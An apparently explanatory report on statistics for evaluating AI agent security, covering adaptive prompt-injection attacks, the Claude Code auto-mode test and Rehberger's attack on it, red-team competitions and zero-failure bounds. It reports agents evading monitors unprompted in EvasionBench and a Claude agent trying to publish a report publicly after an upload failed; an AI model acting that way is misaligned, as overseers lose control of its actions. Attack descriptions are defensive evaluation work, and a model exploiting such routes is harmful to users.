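In an adaptive test, an evaluator with only the three weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. The model resisted the strongest attacker in 87% of scenarios at 150 attempts, and in 66% once the attackers had used their full budget of up to 320. Learning from one scenario to the next helped the attacker even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started with no stored strategies, but in only 5% when it could save and reuse what had worked.

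These percentages are not rates of real harm, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards outside the model and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. They were testing whether the model would follow a stranger's instructions at all, separately from whether it would recognise a dangerous instruction.

An adaptive attack can also fail because the attack is bad. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a defence with software that learns from partial success. It had no success at all against most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

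### 720 attempts without a success

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans for Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a prompt-injection test that the company had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

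The test was careful in some respects. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, so it could not have tuned the models or the classifier to them. The attacks also worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 19.03% of the time with its permission checks off and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on.

But the attacks did not adapt to the system under test. They were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and their average success rate against the newer Claude models was only 0.09% even without auto mode. If each attempt were independent, a model with that rate would have no successful attacks in 720 attempts about half the time, even if auto mode did nothing. All three models would do so about one time in seven. The result is good evidence that the models resist these 72 attacks, but weak evidence about how much protection auto mode adds. Even for attacks of the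 same kind, 720 attempts without a success are consistent with a success rate of a few in a thousand.

The test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, so Anthropic presented the results as a measurement of the underlying model rather than of a complete deployment. It also said that auto mode relies on classification and "does not eliminate risk", and it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison (2026), a software developer, asked for more independent confirmation in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement.

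On 26 August, 19 days after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack aimed at auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), wanted to see how the zero would hold up against a targeted attack. The attack began with a user's request to summarise a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. It worked in 60 to 80% of runs. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts: three of five runs for the main version, and three of five and four of five for two others.

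Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, so neither 60% nor 80% is a reliable estimate of the chance that an attack on Claude Code will work. One success is enough to refute the claim that auto mode is secure against such attacks, so the small sample hardly matters for that claim.

The two results are compatible because the 72 scenarios tested prompt injection, while the attacker was free to try something else. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed malicious instructions from the website.

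*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and says users who need a real boundary should isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network access. Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0.00% figure. Anthropic's position is reasonable for a classifier, but a customer who had seen only the figure could easily have taken it as a much stronger promise.

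### Failures without an opponent

In Run B, the office agent used an old account number although nobody had attacked it. Genuine suppliers don't change banks in whatever way will confuse the agent most, so the company can estimate how often this error happens from a representative sample of its payments. For accidents like this, an average is the right measure, and more testing makes the estimate more precise.

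Anthropic describes three such accidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap. This is an ordinary statistical problem that a randomised experiment could solve.

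The line between accidents and attacks is less clear when the agent itself looks for a way around a control. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites EvasionBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks that each require something a monitor forbids. Nobody told the agents to evade the monitor, but given three tries, they attempted it in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%. An evaluator should test such a monitor as though it faced an attacker, because an agent that keeps trying alternatives will find the monitor's weak points even if it means no harm. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also make ordinary sampling unreliable.

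### Attackers have limits

Even where there is an opponent, assuming the worst possible one can exaggerate the risk. Herley points out that adapting an attack usually takes resources, and that probabilities become useful again if we assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge, ability and budget. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take.

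The unmodified injections in *BrowseSafe++* suggest that most current attackers of browser agents do far less work than that. At most 4.00% of these injections succeeded against any one agent. This figure probably understates the danger, because classifiers and search patterns selected the pages, so the collection excludes any injection they missed. Attacks also take less effort as models improve, and a fraudster who has one good attack can reuse it on many companies. A low rate of successful attacks today is useful for setting an insurance premium, but the rate could rise quickly even if the agent doesn't change.

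### Repairs and guarantees

A correct repair to ordinary software, such as deleting the line that loads an old account number, removes the bug, and a test will then give the same result every time. Patches can be incomplete, and later changes can bring a bug back, but weaknesses in a model or a classifier are harder to remove. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got past the classifier fell from 12% to 7%.

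The penetrate-and-patch problem is therefore worse for models than it was for the computers of the 1970s. The tiger teams kept finding new holes, but they could expect the old ones to stay closed. An evaluator of agents has to look for new attacks and also keep testing the known ones, several times each. The harness, though, is still ordinary software. In September, for example, Anthropic fixed a fault that let Claude Code reach a forbidden web address written in a slightly unusual way, and that repair doesn't depend on what the model does.

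Ordinary code can also support guarantees that testing cannot. Suppose the company's payment tool accepts only the account number in the supplier record, and the agent cannot edit that record. Then the agent cannot pay a different account, however persuasive an email is. This holds only if the code is correct and nobody else alters the record. As Herley explains, every proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can't do, and a successful attack shows that at least one of them was wrong. The guarantee also covers only which account is paid, so the agent could still pay the right supplier twice.

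Progent, a defence in which code outside the model checks tool calls against a policy, was the only one of the five defences in *AutoDojo* to withstand adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also failed to break it, with standard attacks succeeding 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. This is modest evidence, because the adaptive attack used a single handwritten template. But with Progent, the agent's success rate on ordinary office tasks fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, and it needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

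Different risks from the same office agent therefore need different evidence:

| Risk | Who or what is searching for the weakness? | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent happens to use an old account number | Nobody | The failure rate on a representative sample of payments |
| A fraudster's email persuades the agent to pay him | An outsider who can adapt | Adaptive attacks, with the effort stated |
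| The agent gets around a monitor to finish a job | The agent | Adaptive attacks on the monitor |
| The agent pays an account that the payment tool forbids | Possibly an outsider or the agent | Analysis of the tool's code and its assumptions |

A risk can move from one row to another. Run B might happen once in twenty payments if the old account number turns up in the mailbox only by chance. But a fraudster who learns that the agent sometimes trusts emails over the supplier record can email it his own account number and keep rewriting the message until the agent uses that number nearly every time.

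## What can a red-team exercise establish?

A red team needs to persuade the office agent to pay a fraudster only once to prove that it can be done. A month of failed attempts by another team proves much less, and how much depends on who was on the team and what they tried. A reader can't tell from an attack success rate alone which of the following claims the exercise supports. The claims are listed from easiest to hardest to establish.

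| Claim | What supports it | What the red team must report |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One success that somebody has checked | The configuration, the attackers' access, and the record of the run |
| Version B is harder to break than version A | The same effort against both, graded equally well | Access, time, skill, tools and tries for each version, who chose the targets, and the grader's errors on each |
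| Breaking it costs at least so much | A search that spent that much and failed | The same details, with the total in hours or money and a definition of a break |
| No failure exists | No red-team result can support this | |

Access means what the attackers could see and control, and it matters even for the first claim. If the team could edit the supplier record, its success shows what an insider could do, which may matter little to a company worried about strangers. The number of tries hardly matters for that claim, since one success in 10,000 is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof". It produces examples of problems, sometimes ones nobody had thought of, without measuring how often they occur.

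### Success rates and the number of tries

If each try at a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose two office agents each face 1,000 fraud scenarios. One agent has a 1% chance of failing on any try at any scenario. The other always fails in 10 of the scenarios and never fails in the remaining 990. With one try per scenario, both fail about 10 times, a success rate of 1%. With more tries they look very different:

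| Tries per scenario | Scenarios broken if every scenario fails 1% of the time | Scenarios broken if 1% of scenarios always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

The two agents also need different defences. Limiting tries, for example by blocking a sender after a few suspicious emails, helps protect the agent whose weakness is evenly spread. It doesn't protect the other agent, which fails on the first email, but the company can remove that agent's weakness by repairing the ten scenarios. The company can find out which agent it has by rerunning the ten failures. All ten will fail again if the weakness is confined to those scenarios, and probably none will if it is evenly spread.

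Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of that older model by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

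Results for the next version, Opus 4.6, varied widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model released in November, reports both an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, and a break rate, the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area, so the attack success rate alone would make all the areas look safe. Yet a persistent automated search succeeded at least once in most scenarios for cyberattacks, influence operations and prompt injection, and in fewer than half for biology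 and chemistry. The break rate is the more relevant figure for a fraudster who can keep writing to the office agent.

### Comparing two versions

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how comparing success rates can mislead when the methods get different numbers of tries. A well-known study reported that its attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method on 31%. The study had used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but only one response for the older method. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to an old Llama model 50 times each, on a setting that makes its output more random, and got a success on 83% of the requests. The best attack method in a published comparison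 had succeeded on 88%, with a somewhat different grader.

The grader can also create a difference where none exists. On average,

measured rate = true rate × share of real successes the grader recognises + (1 − true rate) × share of failed attacks it wrongly counts

In one of their examples, attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The grader still reports attack success rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. When a single success counts as a break, more tries make the distortion from grading errors worse. With 100 tries per scenario, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe runs at random would report about 63% of scenarios as broken, even if the agent never failed.

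A red-team result also depends on the choice of targets. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, report risk scores for two agent systems, including 65% for privacy in a system of several agents. Before the test, they ran their scenarios against a baseline agent with strong safety instructions and replaced any that drew no worrying response. This is a sensible way to collect hard cases, but the 65% doesn't measure how often agents violate privacy, because the cases that the baseline agent handled well were removed. Chouldechova and colleagues found the opposite problem, targets that were too mild, in a set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests. Only one clearly broke the policy in question.

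A comparison is more reliable when both sides are tested on the same cases. Anthropic compared how well people and auto mode (Claude Code's automatic permission checks) stop dangerous commands. It showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers and tested auto mode on the same commands. The testers rejected 13.6% of them and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large. But the testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer would be at work.

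### Did the repair work?

Testing a repair also means comparing two versions of an agent, which takes more runs than people expect. Suppose a red team's email got the office agent to make a payment in 30% of runs. The developer changes the agent's instructions, someone sends the email ten more times, and no payment goes out. If the repair had done nothing, the probability of ten clean runs would be 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so it very likely had some effect. But if it had only reduced the failure rate to 5%, the probability would be 0.95^10, or 60%, so ten clean runs can't show whether the repair eliminated the failure or only made it less frequent.

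The company needs 59 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. An agent with a 5% failure rate has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of producing 59 clean runs, which is below the 5% threshold. Its chance of producing 58 is 5.1% (0.95^58), so 58 runs are not enough.

Even a good repair can fail this standard. An agent that now fails only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. When that happens, the company should count the failure and continue testing. It must not start again and report only the batch without failures. If an agent still fails 5% of the time, a team that repeats batches of ten runs until one has no failures will need fewer than two batches on average.

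All 59 runs use the same email, so they don't show whether the repair works against the same trick worded differently. To test that, the company needs attacks that the developer didn't have when making the repair.

Apollo Research used a held-out set in its test of auto mode. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. It shared one set of successful attacks with Anthropic and kept the held-out set for the re-test. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks it had missed before, but it now missed about 2% of the attacks it had caught before. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

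Suppose the held-out set had 1,000 attacks and the old classifier missed 12% of them (Anthropic gives the 12% only for the two sets together). The new classifier would catch about 60 of the 120 attacks the old one missed, but miss about 18 of the 880 the old one caught. That is about three new misses for every ten corrected, and a company would want to know what the newly missed attacks contain.

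Some of these changes could be noise. A classifier that doesn't always give the same answer would seem to gain some attacks and lose others even if it hadn't been changed. But noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here there are more than three times as many gains.

So the repair generalised to attacks that Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to. This may be partly because the repair mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, which is useful against many attacks besides the ones Apollo had shared. But Apollo supplied both sets within the same short project, so the held-out attacks probably resemble the ones it shared. An attack from an outsider with a different idea, such as Rehberger's later that month, is a harder test of how far the repair generalises. Anthropic warns against taking 7%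 as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a company could employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest on Gray Swan's platform with $171,800 in prizes. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, AI judges gave the first verdicts, and participants could appeal to experts at a government institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller follow-up with $40,000 in prizes, in which participants could attack only by planting text in material that the agent read. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the platform reopened in October with $300,000 in prizes. Gray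 Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has the results of its November contest.

| | Spring 2025 | Follow-up (published March 2026) | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 | 5.7 million |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

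The competitions count attempts differently, so the last row is weak evidence that agents have hardly become any safer. In November, an attempt was any message from a participant. In the follow-up, it was a whole interaction with the agent, and counting only the attacks that participants submitted for judging gives a rate of 12.8%. The 2025 paper gives an average rate of 12.7%, much higher than 3.4%, probably because it divides by user sessions. The scenarios, models and attackers also changed each time.

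Comparisons within one competition are better. In the follow-up, the organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November they ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers could choose their targets, so effort was still uneven, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

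Participants in the follow-up broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken Opus in about 30 scenarios. Its weaknesses were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, though participants may also have given up early on scenarios that looked hopeless.

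Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the attackers could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. I would be wary of the phrase "upper bound".

An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official rate. The official rate therefore leaves out actions that are just as harmful, such as paying a fraudster and mentioning it to the user.

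Replaying attacks after each competition helps show which models a test set's attacks should come from. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A strong model can therefore get a perfect score on attacks collected from a weak one. After the 2025 competition, the organisers replayed selected successful attacks against 19 models. With one query per scenario, these attacks broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten they broke nearly all of them for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks.

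CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government commentary on the follow-up, stresses that attackers succeeded at least once against every model, which is the claim such competitions establish beyond doubt.

### What does it cost to break an agent?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An automated toolkit combined known methods and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI counted a model as broken in an area when one reusable attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in that area. Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The toolkit did not break Claude Fable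 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that doing so this way would cost more than $14,000.

The $58 is a ceiling on what an attacker with these tools needs to spend. The $14,000 is a floor only for this toolkit, because someone with a better idea might need just an afternoon. FAR.AI likewise notes that the result "is not a certificate of safety" and that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of such attacks about tenfold.

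Expert time is another measure of how hard a model is to attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's red team took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system the team tested was still vulnerable. The time needed also depends on the type of harm. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a buyer needs a separate figure for each type.

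Estimates of the effort needed for a successful attack go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers' tools improve. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, OpenAI has trained a red-teaming model, GPT-Red, that succeeds more often than human red-teamers. An attack that took experts hours in 2025 may now cost only a modest amount in computing.

### Searching for different failures

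A red team that gets a prize for every successful attack has a reason to repeat whatever works, so the number of successes can be a misleading guide to how many types of attack it has found. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated search had found four types of attack after 20 runs. Continuing to 100 runs raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 54 but found no new types.

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, built a search that aims for variety from the start. It works in two stages:

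1. A language model reads the list of an agent's tools and proposes specific harms, such as leaking a password. For each harm it writes several test cases. It sees the cases it has already written and must produce one with a different sequence of tool calls or a different source of danger.
2. A second model tries to make the agent fail on each case. It studies what the agent did on the previous attempt and revises the case, for up to three attempts.

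For each combination of agent and type of risk, SIRAJ's cases covered 28.4 distinct sequences of tool calls on average, against 5.8 for the fixed benchmark Agent-SafetyBench. Most of that gap comes from size, since SIRAJ had 1,920 cases and the benchmark had 429. When SIRAJ was cut to 429 cases, it covered 6.6 sequences, but neither set could have scored much higher at that size, because it allows only 6.7 cases per combination. A fairer comparison is with a version of SIRAJ that proposed harms in the same way and also generated 30 cases per combination, but generated each case without reference to the earlier ones. That version covered 18.3 sequences, so the instruction to make new cases different from earlier ones raised the variety by about 55%.

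Within three attempts, the search made GPT-5 fail on 78.1% of a sample of the cases, including 54.3% of those it had refused at first. A prompt telling the agent to put safety first lowered the overall failure rate for the smaller GPT-5-mini from 74.7% to 53.8%. All these models are old now, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated environments are simpler than real ones. Different sequences of tool calls may also expose the same weakness, as when an agent leaks a password by email and then in a chat message.

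### When the red team stops finding things

Suppose the office agent's red team found twenty failures in its first month and one in its sixth. The agent may have become safer, or the team may have run out of ideas.

The follow-up competition gives reason to suspect that a low success rate may reflect the red team's limits. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts over the whole contest, with no sign of levelling off. For several models the curve turned sharply upwards between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found a better approach and similar attacks followed. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks from a single participant worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An evaluator who stopped before that participant had the idea would have seen a steady, low success rate and no sign of the later successes.

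A red-team exercise can also find no failures because it tested only a narrow target. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret by emailing an agent that ran on Opus 4.6. Nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 attempts, which Willison takes as a sign that developers' training against such attacks is working. The result is decent evidence that this agent, which had explicit rules against revealing secrets, keeps a secret from people who email it. It provides little evidence about other goals or other routes of attack. Attackers eventually beat the same model 78.6% of the time through a graphical interface.

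A falling attack success rate is even harder to interpret when the model has been trained against the red team. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and prompt injections then succeeded much less often. If the later test uses the same attacker, part of the improvement may be specific to that attacker.

The company can test the red team as well as the agent. It can secretly put an old, repaired fault back into a copy of the agent and see whether the team finds it. Finding it shows that the team's methods still work, at least for faults of that kind, but if the team misses it, its failure to find faults in the real agent is weak evidence that few exist. The company can also hire a second team that has not seen the first one's notes. If the second team finds five new kinds of failure in a week, the first team had run out of ideas. The overlap between the two teams' findings also gives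 some idea of how many faults both have missed.

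## How much do runs without a failure prove?

A long series of tests without a failure limits how often an agent can be failing. Calculating the limit takes one line of algebra, but it assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the runs the claim is about, and agent tests often break both assumptions.

### The zero-failure bound

The calculation that gave 59 clean runs for testing a repair works for any failure rate. If the office agent fails with probability p on every run, independently of the other runs, its chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen n clean runs can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%, so the upper limit is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

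95% upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the 200 tasks in the company's benchmark were a fair sample of its payments, a perfect score would give a limit of 1.5%. An agent at that limit would misdirect about 30 of the company's 2,000 monthly payments.

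| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at one run per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

A test with one failure can still put an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take roughly 4,740 runs instead of 2,995. A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, needs about 45 runs without a failure to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

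*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The 95% is not the probability that this agent's rate is below the limit, which would also depend on how reliable the agent seemed before the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight safety benchmarks with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to test for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but the largest has only 2,100, too few to test for 1 in 1,000. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts.

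Clean results are still informative about common failures. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's calculation, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios?

In the test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.42%. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add hardly any information, so the effective sample size is about 72 and the upper limit rises to about 4.1%.

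Statisticians call this problem clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 when runs of the same scenario always give the same result. With n runs in all and m runs per scenario,

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
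|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The three middle limits come from a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own success rate and the rates follow a smooth distribution. Kaur recommends such a model over putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula. That shortcut would give a limit of 2.3% instead of 1.4% at a correlation of 0.5.

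The 720 results don't show which row applies, because with no successes there is no way to see whether successes cluster in the same scenarios. The attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with its permission checks off might help, since 137 of 720 succeeded. If nearly all of these came from 14 or 15 scenarios, the correlation between repeats is high. Without such evidence, 4.1% is the safer figure to quote, because it holds for any correlation between repeats, as long as the scenarios are independent.

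In other tests, the correlation is often high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, and the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Repeating the problems any number of times would shrink the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. The models gave single answers at a setting that makes output less random, so the correlation may be lower for agents.

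Variants of a question cluster in the same way. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, averages about 45 questions per underlying rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so a model's whole result is worth only about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Asking a judge model to grade the same item again can add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item on one benchmark were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

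Red-teaming can produce an extreme form of clustering. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the result of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without the first expert's notes.

New scenarios are therefore usually a better use of a test budget than repeats. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as differences between runs. In that example, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than testing ten tasks 40 times each. The company still needs some repeats to catch a failure like the one in Run B, which happens in only some runs of the same task.

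Both limits for the auto mode test apply only to scenarios drawn in the same way, meaning further scenarios that Trajectory Labs, the testing company, would write and optimise against Claude Opus 4.7. This is because, as Kaur explains, a test with no failures is compatible with any failure rate in real use if failures occur only in situations that the test almost never samples.

### Will the next runs be clean too?

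A company about to switch on the agent wants to know the chance of a failure next month. Calculating it requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believed about the failure rate before the test. A uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The calculation then has three steps:

1. After n clean runs, the probability density at each failure rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, so low rates have become more plausible.
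2. If the rate is p, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is (1 − p)^m.
3. Averaging this chance over all values of p gives (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, the chance is just over one half, so after 720 clean attempts there is only about an even chance that the next 720 will also be clean. After a perfect score on 200 representative tasks, the chance of getting through a month of 2,000 payments without a failure is 201 ÷ 2,201, or about 9%.

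Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for software that runs continuously. After a thousand hours without a failure, the software has even odds of running another thousand without one. Establishing even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

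The uniform prior is unrealistic, since nobody expects a commercial agent to be as likely to fail on nearly every run as on hardly any. Littlewood and Strigini agree, so they also ask how much prior confidence an observer would need. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to be 50% confident that a system will survive a million hours, after a 1,000-hour test without a failure, must already be 46% confident before the test, which therefore adds only four percentage points.

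A developer's track record also provides limited assurance. If we start with no opinion of its methods, and all n of its previous products met a very high standard, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so after ten successes there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short.

Changes to the software make it harder to accumulate runs without a failure. A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in a repaired program must come from a long period without failures after the repair. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If a provider updates an agent every few weeks, each version may be replaced before it completes enough runs to support a strong claim.

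Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often tend to be found and fixed first. In test data from a command-and-control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

### Reliability that testing alone cannot show

Some reliability requirements are far too strict for testing to demonstrate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

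They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote. Separate teams make similar mistakes, so the versions' failures are not independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Suppose each of the three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 100,000 hours, engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 300, and a year of testing would probably show no joint failures.

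A company can make the same mistake when a second model checks the agent's payments. If the agent chooses a wrong account once in 100 payments and the checker misses one wrong account in 100, the pair lets through one wrong payment in 10,000, but only if their errors are independent. The checker adds little protection if both models rely on the same outdated email, so the company has to test them together.

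A payment agent doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight computer, and it makes far fewer decisions. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can demonstrate very high reliability for a system with infrequent inputs if each test is quick. The company's agent makes 24,000 payments a year. To have a 95% chance of misdirecting none of them, it needs a failure rate below about 1 in 470,000. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate takes 1.4 million runs without a failure. A thousand machines, each completing one run a minute, could finish them in a day.

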